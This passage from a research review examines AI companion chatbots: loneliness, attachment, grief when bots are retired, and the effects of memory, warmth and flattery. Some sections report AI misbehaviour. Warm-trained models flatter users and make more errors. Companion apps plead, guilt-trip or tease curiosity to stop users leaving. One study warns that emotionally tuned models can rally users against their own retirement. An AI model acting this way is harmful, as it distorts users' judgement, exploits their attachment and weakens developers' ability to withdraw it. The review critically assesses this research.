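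A more serious problem is that the researchers measured bot use, time with people and wellbeing together in the second survey, and had not asked about time with people in the first. They cannot tell whether anyone's social life had shrunk, which is what displacement means. A man who became depressed between the surveys might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to a bot. His answers would fit the displacement model even though the bot was not the reason he saw less of his friends. Adjusting for his wellbeing a year earlier would not help, because he was well then.

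To address the timing, the team simulated what people's bot use might have been between the surveys by blending their first and second answers and adding random noise. Greater use was still linked to lower wellbeing in every blend, but the link weakened as the blend gave more weight to the first survey. Recent use may matter more, but the same pattern would appear if low wellbeing led people to use bots more. The simulated answers add no information about whether the bot use or the low wellbeing came first.

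In addition, 63% of participants did not return, most of them because they had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. Those who did return had been less intensive users and less happy at the start, so the study lost many of the people who were most important to follow. The researchers adjusted their results for each person's estimated likelihood of returning, but this helps only if their model captured the reasons people left. If some had found a full-time job and a busier social life, for instance, the adjustment could easily have missed it.

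### Does loneliness come first?

More frequent surveys give a better idea of the order of events. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four, according to Hedrih's (2026) *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. At each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people were not in anything like a relationship with a bot.

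The researchers measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. On both, lonelier people tended to use chatbots more four months later, as the selection account predicts. The results in the other direction were less consistent. When people's social chatbot use went up, they tended to feel more isolated at the next survey, but their score on the broader measure did not fall significantly.

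Dunn's explanation for this, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatting would be unlikely to change it, whereas feelings of isolation change more easily. That is plausible, but a single question is also a cruder measure, and a finding that appears on only one of two measures is less secure. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

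Their design still rules out more than the Stanford follow-up does. Chatbot use came four months before the increase in isolation, so that increase cannot have caused it. The surveys also asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. People who had been through a break-up felt less connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, so break-ups are unlikely to explain the result. A slower change, such as a worsening illness or a failing marriage, could still increase chatbot use first and isolation later.

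In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan and colleagues combined their interviews with an analysis of people's Reddit posts before and after they engaged with companion chatbots. They matched these users to similar people who had not done so and compared how the two groups' language changed. This method accounts for fixed differences between the groups and for trends that affect everyone on the site. The companion users began to express more emotion and write more about other people, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

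The result is worrying, but there are two ways it could have arisen without the companions doing harm. Someone who gets used to confiding in a bot may become more willing to write about loneliness without being any lonelier. Matching users on their past posts also misses any crisis they had not yet written about. If that crisis led them to try a companion, their language would have become more negative anyway.

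### Weighing selection against displacement

The evidence for selection is stronger. Folk and Dunn found it on both of their measures, and it helps explain what Character.AI users confide and why those with fewer friends want companionship. But bots could still do harm. Loneliness could lead people to a bot that then makes them slightly lonelier, which is how Folk and Dunn tentatively read their results. A strong cycle of this kind should increase chatbot use over time, yet average social use in their study did not change significantly over the year. Any such cycle is therefore either weak or confined to a minority of users.

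Trials avoid the selection problem, but their results on loneliness conflict, and they tend to be too short and involve too little use to test whether companions displace time with other people. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants for only ten minutes a day, which hardly reduces time with others, and even the trial by Kirk and colleagues lasted only four weeks. These conditions are very different from talking to a companion for three hours every night.

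In-person contact was also shrinking well before these bots existed. The Association for Psychological Science reports an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer of audio recordings from more than 2,000 people, in which words spoken per day fell by about 338 each year from 2005 to 2019. Some heavy users may have turned to a bot after their conversations with people had already dwindled.

Whether a bot displaces time with people also depends on what the user would have done instead. A student who spends an hour with a companion misses out on company if her flatmates are talking in the kitchen, but she may miss nothing if she would otherwise have watched television. The Stanford follow-up measured total time with people, so it can't distinguish these cases. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that it isn't known whether chatbots help people who are severely lonely.

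## How does dependence form, and what happens when the bot changes or disappears?

People can become attached to a friendly bot within weeks, even as the pleasure of talking to it fades. In a four-week British trial, a warm, sociable bot left people sadder about ending their conversations than a cold one did, but it did not improve their wellbeing. Most were probably only mildly attached. People who lose an AI companion they have had for months or years sometimes describe the loss as a bereavement.

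### How a bond develops

Relationships with bots seem to form gradually, as human ones do. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a 12-week study in which Skjuve and colleagues followed 25 chatbot users. The relationships broadly fitted social penetration theory, a 1970s account in which people become close by revealing more and more about themselves. But users varied a great deal in how much they disclosed and how their relationships developed.

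*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes four steps: the user comes to see the bot as able to think and act, begins to feel something like friendship with it, talks and confides more, and finally becomes attached. Survey answers from 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI fitted this sequence, but each person answered all the questions at once, so the survey can't establish the order. When the researchers swapped the second and third steps, about half of the links they had found remained statistically significant.

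The team then had 110 of these users talk to a new, plain bot once a week for four weeks. At first people saw it differently from their own companion, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Those who thought highly of their own companion also tended to think highly of the new bot. Part of the bond may therefore come from the user's own habits and expectations, which can carry over to a new bot. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, though, and some of the convergence could have come from people who disliked the bot dropping out. All the participants already had a companion, so the study doesn't show how quickly a newcomer would bond with one.

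### Liking and wanting

Attachment is different from enjoyment. The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the pull towards having it again. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. In their experiments, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine still showed signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar, but would not go and get it. Addiction can produce the reverse, wanting without much liking, as when a smoker craves cigarettes but barely enjoys them.

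Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether something similar happens with bots. A decline in pleasure is not alarming by itself. The excitement of a new marriage also fades, but the couple usually come to understand and support each other better. It would be more worrying if people wanted the bot more while liking it less and getting nothing else from it.

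### A dial for warmth

To vary how hard a bot tried to build a bond, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers before the model produces each fragment of its reply. The team assembled thousands of example conversations, each with two possible replies. One was relationship-seeking, for instance because it expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own or showed investment in the user, and the other was cold and formal. From these pairs they trained a single list of numbers, the steering vector. Adding it to the activations at one layer makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes cold ones more likely:

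adjusted activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 by setting the multiplier λ (lambda) to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model behaves as usual at 0, is warmest at 1 and is most distant at −1.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to drop them. When simulated users asked models to change their manner halfway through a conversation, those with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that the bot seemed steadily warmer as λ, the steering strength, rose and that it remained almost as coherent.

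Steering also had the side effect of changing how sycophantic the model was, meaning how much it agreed with and flattered users. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. So the warm bots probably flattered people more, which may account for some of their effect.

These doses are close to those of commercial products. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched the steered model at about λ = 0.27.

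### What changed over four weeks

The main study began with 2,028 British adults, who had a short chat with their bot every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five versions. They also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics, such as health and relationships, or debated British policy, and whether the bot remembered earlier chats. People rated the bot after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. In a second study, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session and completed a follow-up survey about a month later.

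The table gives the average differences in the four-week study, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The first column of figures compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm rather than cold bot | Emotional rather than policy topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Separation distress (sadness when the week's conversations ended) | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
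| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the bot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal things | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

After the first conversation, people rated the warm bots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4. The cold bots' ratings rose by about 0.19 points a session, while the warm bots' fell by 0.17. The bot's manner seems to have mattered less as people got used to it, whether it was warm or cold.

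Meanwhile, separation distress rose by about two points a week across all the versions, and faster with the warmer ones. Most of this increase came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good rather than stopping for the weekend as they had on earlier Fridays. Participants were therefore answering the same question about a bigger loss, and some of the apparent growth in wanting may be a reaction to the study ending.

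By contrast, people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with the warmer bots. This doesn't fit the idea that bonds with bots deepen as bonds between people do, at least when researchers assign the bot.

Appeal and attachment both peaked with moderately relationship-seeking bots and were lower with the warmest ones. This is awkward for developers because a bot can encourage dependence without being gushing, and commercial models are moving towards that moderate range.

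Self-reports of attachment can be unreliable, so the researchers also tested it by giving people a choice. At the end of the month, they told people that the servers were about to shut down and that they could say goodbye to their bot or finish straight away. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it, compared with 28% in the single-session study. Those who said goodbye were also much sadder about the conversations ending, averaging 66 out of 100 against 36 for those who didn't. But the choice didn't measure only affection, since many people also said goodbye to the coldest bot, perhaps out of curiosity. Of those, 16% felt worse about it afterwards.

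Over the month, people with warm bots also became more inclined to seek companionship from AI in future, while a single session made no difference a month later. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's research, Gausen says that people "actually sought more AI companionship" while enjoying it less, but the trial measured only what they intended to do. The trial better supports Gausen's warning about training models on short-term preferences, since people's early ratings overstated how engaging they would find a warm bot a month later.

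### One extra case in 23

Averages can't show whether the same people wanted the bot more and liked it less. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted two trends for each participant, one for liking (how likeable and engaging they found the bot) and one for wanting (their separation distress). Then they sorted people by whether each trend went up or down:

| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
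|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 44.8% |
| Dependency | Down | Up | 23.4% |
| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 19.1% |
| Satiation | Up | Down | 12.7% |

The dependency profile was more common with warm bots. One version of the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.28 and a number needed to harm of 23, meaning that for every 23 people who used a warm bot, one more had the profile than would have otherwise. Another version gives an odds ratio of 1.32 and a number needed to harm of 20.

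To see where the 23 comes from, start with the cold bots, where about 21% of people must have fitted the profile for the figures to agree. The odds of fitting it are the share who do divided by the share who don't:

0.21 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.266

Multiplying by the odds ratio gives the odds with a warm bot, which convert back into a share:

0.266 × 1.28 ≈ 0.340, and 0.340 ÷ 1.340 ≈ 25.4%

The difference is 4.4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23. With an odds ratio of 1.32, the share rises to 26% and the difference to one extra person in every 20. The effect was larger when a warm bot also discussed emotional subjects, the combination closest to what companion apps offer. Compared with a cold bot that debated policy, this combination produced one extra case for every 12 people.

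"Dependency" and "harm" are strong words for what the researchers measured. A psychiatrist diagnosing an addiction would ask whether someone had tried and failed to stop, or was neglecting work or family. A person fits the profile if their liking for the bot falls and their sadness at the end of the week rises, even slightly. A woman whose liking fell from 80 to 78 while her sadness rose from 10 to 13 would fit it, though she might be content.

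The profile also puts bots that make a good first impression at a disadvantage. Ratings of warm bots started high and tended to fall, while ratings of cold bots started lower and tended to rise. At the end of the month, people still found the warm bots more engaging on average. Someone in the dependency group could therefore like their bot more than someone in the engagement group did. The finding doesn't depend entirely on tiny changes, because the average gap between the wanting and liking trends was also clearly wider in the companion-like conditions. The profile is best read as an early warning sign, but nobody has yet tested whether it is linked to later problems.

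Some people became more attached than others, whichever bot they had. Heavy users of AI scored 11 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it. Participants who were lonelier and had fewer social ties found the bots slightly less engaging but were more interested in having an AI companion in future. The team ran 104 tests of whether warm, emotional conversations affected particular groups more strongly, and none gave a clear result. This doesn't show that lonely people are safe, because trials need many more participants to detect differences of this kind.

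### No gain in wellbeing

Warm bots made people feel about three points more positive straight after a chat than cold ones did, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) or on social health. The trial was large enough for its confidence intervals to rule out a benefit much above a tenth of a standard deviation, at least for a few minutes' use a day over four weeks. It compared warm bots only with colder ones, not with having no bot.

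Discussing their emotional lives left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month than debating policy did. The gap is 0.06 standard deviations in one version of the paper and 0.09 in another, enough to move a person in the middle of a group of 100 down two to four places.

To find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the policy debates did some good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one session. The policy group had better emotional health than the single-session group, while the emotional group was about the same. The researchers therefore suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed out on a benefit they could have had from talking about something else.

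That interpretation relies on the weakest comparison in the paper. People were randomly assigned to topics within each study but not to the studies themselves, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment for their starting scores didn't capture. The comparison of goodbye rates has the same problem. The small gap between emotional and policy topics is more reliable because it comes from random assignment, though the result doesn't show why the gap arose.

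### When a companion changes

Losing a bot at the end of a trial is easier because everyone knows the date in advance. Users of commercial bots often get less warning. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which an operator withdrew, restricted or altered a bot that people used for company. In 20 cases the operator gave no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. The most common reason was safety or regulation, which played a part in 15 cases.

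Replika's users went through one of the first such changes in February 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play without notice. People could still talk to their companions about other things, but Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, record that users called the altered companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". De Freitas and colleagues studied the same episode and, according to Do and colleagues, found that users could feel that their companion's identity had changed, mourn it and suffer worse mental health, even though the app still worked.

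Later that year another companion app, Soulmate, shut down with about a week's notice. Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 of its users around that time. Many described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. Some held digital funerals.

The biggest public protest was over GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had never sold as a companion. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users objected. The following month the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

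Some users grieved for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. One, quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), mourned "Hugh", their "best AI friend and emotional support cryptid", and wished for a chance to say goodbye. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese user who had cried all morning, but also others who complained only that the new model reasoned badly or was inconsistent.

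*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment supports reading these protests as grief, rather than as a rational judgement that the new model was worse. Wu examined 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o and found that people wrote about the relationship they had built up, but also about whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI had treated them reasonably. One person can have both kinds of reason, as when a novelist who has spent a year learning to work with one model misses its company and is also right that the next one writes worse dialogue. Neither account shows how many of GPT-4o's users minded the change, because posts under a campaign's hashtag show what campaigners think.

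*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 shows that users' opposition can work. Even if the model intends nothing, a company may find it harder to withdraw a faulty model that people love.

Character.AI faced lawsuits and pressure from regulators after a 14-year-old who used the app died by suicide. In October 2025 the company said that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by late November, and it first limited them to two hours a day. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban "much-needed" but note that some users described losing access as "absolute hell".

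### How much distress follows

Individual posts can't show whether distress rose across a whole community, so Do and colleagues studied the 19 disruptions that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums about the affected platforms, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to measure the share that expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and to score the emotional tone of grief-related words.

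The study used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and checks whether the figures jump when it happens. General changes in mood could also cause a jump, so the model included, as controls, three forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa that the disruptions should not have affected.

When a disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% on average. The odds rose by 6% for stress and about 11% for suicidal thoughts. These are relative changes, so if 20 in every 1,000 posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, about 22 would do so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a range from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. After the initial rise, stress eased slightly each day.

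The kind of change mattered more than whether the service stayed online. Some changes removed or restricted something people relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. These led to a 46% larger rise in the odds of suicidal language than other changes did, and a 35% larger rise for loneliness. When the operator offered no help with the transition, the rise in loneliness was 49% larger. With only 19 events, these comparisons could depend heavily on a few of them.

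The study probably overstates the effect of a typical change, because the researchers included a case only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly or if users had lost access altogether. Upset users may also post more than contented ones after an update, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mental health had changed. Software designed to detect suicidal thoughts might also wrongly flag a post that says a company has killed the writer's best friend. The researchers describe their results as changes in what communities express, not in individuals' health.

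Poonsiriwong and colleagues closely read posts about endings on five Reddit forums about relationships with AI. Grief was most intense among people who saw their companion as very human. Those who thought a change could be reversed often got stuck in repeated attempts to fix it. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, though they may already have been readier to leave.

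The paper connects the difficulty of moving on with ambiguous loss, psychologists' term for the loss of someone who is neither fully present nor clearly gone, such as a missing soldier or a parent with dementia. A user can experience this kind of loss when a companion keeps its name and picture but its manner changes overnight. Within a few weeks, people in Hwang's study came to see a new bot much as they saw their own companion, so a replacement might eventually help. But those participants still had their original companion, so they were not comparing the new bot with one they had just lost.

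### What grief can show

Grief alone doesn't show that a relationship was harmful. People are often devastated when a dog dies, but few conclude that the dog was bad for them. Similarly, the messages about GPT-4o are evidence that some users valued it a great deal.

Users' grief at losing a bot is not evidence that it was doing them good. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people became more attached to warm bots without any gain in wellbeing, so people can miss a bot that wasn't helping them. To tell whether it was helping, a researcher would need to know what the user's life was like before the loss, including whether they had drifted away from friends and whether they could cut down their use when they wanted to. People posting in the first days of grief rarely include this information.

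Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a married father who played a prince in an AI chat app, with a female knight as his protector. The role-play gave him peace and freedom that he didn't always feel in real life. But he noticed that he was spending more and more time on the app and thinking about it constantly, so he deleted it. Afterwards he felt empty. His sadness is a sign of what the app had given him, but it doesn't mean he was wrong to leave, because he had good reasons to.

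The distress of suddenly losing an AI companion is a harm in itself, even if the relationship was good. Human relationships often loosen or end in familiar ways, such as when someone moves away or changes jobs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint and that there are no accepted customs for leaving one. The relationship can continue until the user gives it up or the company ends it without giving the user a say.

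A company can still shut down a dangerous bot that its users would miss, but it has reason to do so carefully. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who were warned that an immersive AI conversation was about to end felt less loss than people whose conversation ended suddenly. The warning helped the most attached people most. A warning may be less help to someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years. GPT-4o's users had six months after its first removal to find an alternative, but some were still campaigning to keep it when OpenAI retired it.

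## Do memory, warmth and flattery raise the risk?

The evidence of harm is clearer for flattery than for warmth or memory. People who discussed a quarrel with a flattering bot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the bot more. A warm tone seems fairly harmless by itself, but training a model to be warm can make it agree with users when they are wrong. Memory made little measurable difference over a month.

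### A bot that remembers

A bot's memory is saved text that its software feeds back to the model. Months of conversation are too much to feed back in full, so after each chat a model may write a note of what seems worth keeping. It might note, for example, that the user's sister is having an operation in March. When a new message arrives, the software looks for notes with a related meaning. If the user writes that she is dreading the spring, the bot can ask about the operation.

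Memory could plausibly help or harm users. A bot with notes on last month's panic attacks may give better advice. But after a user has confided in one bot for two years, it takes more effort to start again with another bot, or with a friend who knows none of the story.

In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a bot with access to their earlier chats and others a bot without it. The first group rated how much the bot seemed to remember at 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 in the second. Memory also moved people about 3 points towards seeing the bot as a friend instead of a tool, and about 4.5 points towards thinking that AI seems conscious. It made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the bot, or to their emotional and social health.

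Warmth had much larger effects on the same beliefs. Compared with cold bots, warm ones moved people 14 points towards "friend" and 11 points towards thinking that AI seems conscious. Even among people whose bot could not see earlier chats, those with a warm bot rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one did. A sympathetic reply can evidently feel personal even if anyone else would have got much the same words.

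The trial is good evidence that memory doesn't quickly harm people, but it can't show much about long relationships. Each participant had at most 21 sessions of five to ten minutes, or at most three and a half hours in total. Someone who talks to a companion every night for two years gives it hundreds of hours of material. Participants also knew the study would end after a month, so they had little reason to build a shared history. And a company can use stored history in ways the researchers did not, such as sending a notification on the anniversary of a bereavement.

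### A bot that sounds like its user

Personalisation can also mean giving the bot a personality like the user's. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (2026) describes three experiments. In each, 100 people wrote to two versions of a bot, knowing it was an AI. In the first experiment, people with anxiety felt a stronger connection to the version that used the language of an anxious person than to the one that did not. In the second, extroverts felt closer to a bot that imitated an extrovert. The third experiment measured each person's personality, and people preferred a bot that copied it to one that reversed every trait.

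The reversed bot makes the last result hard to interpret. A woman who describes herself as kind and organised would have chosen between a kind, organised bot and a rude, careless one. She might like the first without caring whether it resembled her. The result for anxiety is more striking because an anxious manner is not obviously pleasant, so its appeal to anxious people probably comes from similarity.

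Feeling close to a bot that sounds anxious isn't necessarily harmful, since people often find it a relief to talk to someone who shares their troubles. The danger is that anxious remarks from each side can prompt more from the other and keep the user worrying. The psychologist Amanda Rose coined the term "co-rumination" for friends' habit of repeatedly going over the same problems together. In studies of children and teenagers, she found that it was linked to closer friendships but also to more anxiety and depression, particularly among girls. A bot can continue such a conversation all night, whereas a friend eventually gets tired or changes the subject.

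A therapist would usually acknowledge a client's fear but stay calm, so that the client can see that somebody else is not alarmed. A bot that echoes the fear can't do this. If a company adjusted each persona to make the user feel as connected as possible, it could unintentionally give anxious users bots that sound anxious. The experiments were too brief to show whether that would make anyone's anxiety worse.

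### How ratings reward agreement

Developers usually train models on people's choices between pairs of replies. Suppose a man writes that he shouted at his sister for arriving late to their father's birthday. One reply assures him that he had every right to be annoyed, and the other asks how she might have felt. If 60% of raters prefer the first, that is only a mild preference. But training can turn it into a strong habit. In the standard theory, the model's odds of giving the first reply change like this:

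new odds = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The raters' odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. β controls how closely the developer keeps the model to its earlier behaviour. Researchers often set it at 0.1, which makes the exponent, 1/β, equal to 10. If the model was equally likely to give either reply before training, its new odds are 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so it would take the man's side 98% of the time. In practice the shift is usually smaller, because developers stop training early and reward other qualities too. But the raters judge only the reply and don't learn whether he made up with his sister.

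Developers normally ask whether an AI does what its user wants, but over a long relationship the AI can change what the user wants. A user may then become more satisfied with the AI while their life gets worse. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues discuss this problem in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*. They propose judging a system partly by how it behaves within the relationship that it and its user create together, which they call socioaffective alignment.

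One objection is that friends, teachers and novels also change what people want, and few people think that is wrong. The paper's test is whether the influence serves people's basic psychological needs or exploits them. That is a better standard than whether people approve at the time, but needs can conflict. Respecting a lonely man's autonomy may mean accepting that he prefers a bot's company, even if he would be happier with more human friends. The four-week trial gives the argument some support, since warm bots increased people's interest in AI companionship without improving their wellbeing.

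### The cost of a warmer model

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a model can become warmer without becoming less truthful. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

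The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the subject. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which overstates the average effect on plain questions.

The gap grew in the situations that matter most for emotional support. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, 11 points higher when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 points higher when the message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion. A summary of the same title by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models called this a hoax, but a warm one replied that coughing was "an interesting response".

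Training on any new style might have damaged the models, so the researchers also trained three of them to sound cold. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, caused similar errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

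The study's main weakness is its definition of warmth, which included validating language as well as empathy and informality. A model that learns to tell people their feelings are valid may easily start agreeing with their factual claims too, so some of the extra agreement may have been built into the training. The result is still relevant, because companies may well define warmth the same way, but the study doesn't show whether a model could be kind without being so agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but say nobody yet knows whether this would work.

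All five models date from 2024, and commercial developers may have better ways to train a persona. It is also unclear how often people ask a factual question while confiding in a bot. They probably do so less often than in the tests, but the questions could be serious, as when a depressed user asks whether it's safe to stop taking medication.

### Taking the user's side

Most questions that people bring to an emotional support bot can't be answered from a reference book. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines a broader kind of flattery, in which a model approves of what the user has done. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the average for the 11 models tested was apparently 48 percentage points higher.

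The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Reddit users' judgements are not authoritative, but the researchers obtained similar results with judgements from people recruited elsewhere.

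The team tested what this approval does in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with an AI, randomly assigned to either endorse or criticise their behaviour. Compared with people whose bot was critical, those with the flattering bot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined being in someone else's dispute.

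In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, about 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

People nevertheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the bot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own opinion. Flattery is therefore hard to correct through user ratings, because the people it misleads are likely to score it highly.

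One reason for caution is that the experiments had no neutral bot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the critical bot persuading people to apologise. Another is that nobody established who had been at fault in the live chats. A woman who stops apologising to a bullying brother, for example, may have had good advice. The paper's title also refers to dependence, but the researchers measured whether people intended to return after one conversation, not whether they were distressed without the bot.

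One of the experiments separated flattery from warmth by giving people the same advice in either a friendly, human-like style or a neutral one. The style made no significant difference to whether they thought they were right or wanted to make amends, and neither did telling them that the advice came from an AI instead of a person. So the approval changed people's judgement, whatever its tone. Together with the work of Ibrahim and colleagues, this suggests that the main danger of training for warmth is the agreement that tends to come with it.

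### When the user says goodbye

A bot can also discourage people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) audits how leading companion apps respond to a goodbye. The researchers held short conversations on six apps, said they were leaving and classified 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The sixth app was Flourish, the wellbeing app whose trial De Freitas had co-authored, and none of its replies were manipulative.

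The audit can't show whether the companies intended this. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a character somebody wrote as a jealous lover will object to a goodbye. But the companies still choose which characters to promote and whether to let them beg users to stay.

To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat with a bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot gave a randomly assigned reply, and participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that gave it.

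| The bot's answer to a goodbye | Average time stayed | Average further messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
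| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative answers kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they were enjoying themselves. Of the people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One reassured the bot that it had "been more than enough". Others were annoyed, and one asked whether the bot was threatening them. The hint that the bot had something to say worked through curiosity, and everyone who replied to it wanted to know what that was. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't require much of a bond.

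Making users curious was the most effective tactic and the one they resented least. Users may punish an app that pleads or threatens, but they have little reason to complain about being made curious. De Freitas reports that suspicion was a partial defence, since the tactic worked less well on people who thought the bot was trying to manipulate them.

Staying an extra minute and a half does little harm, and part of the effect comes from ordinary manners, since most people would answer someone who said they had one more thing to say. The hint also made up only about 16% of the manipulative replies in the audit, which means it followed roughly one goodbye in 17 on those five apps. The researchers did not measure wellbeing. The tactic is more worrying for someone trying to cut down, because they most need the bot to let the conversation end when they say goodbye.

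### Eight models under pressure

A deep attachment builds over many conversations, and Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested in *CoMPASS* whether models go along with it as it develops. They had one language model play users who became steadily more attached, and recorded how eight other models replied. The users were a computer science student, a married writer, a lawyer and a recently widowed engineer. Each began with an ordinary request, such as help with an exam.

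The simulated user then escalated in one of three ways: it treated the bot as human, declared affection, or handed over its decisions and gave up on people. Another set of conversations combined all three, and a control set had no escalation. The simulated user was told to continue for up to 12 exchanges, even if the bot objected. Five repeats of every combination produced 800 conversations.

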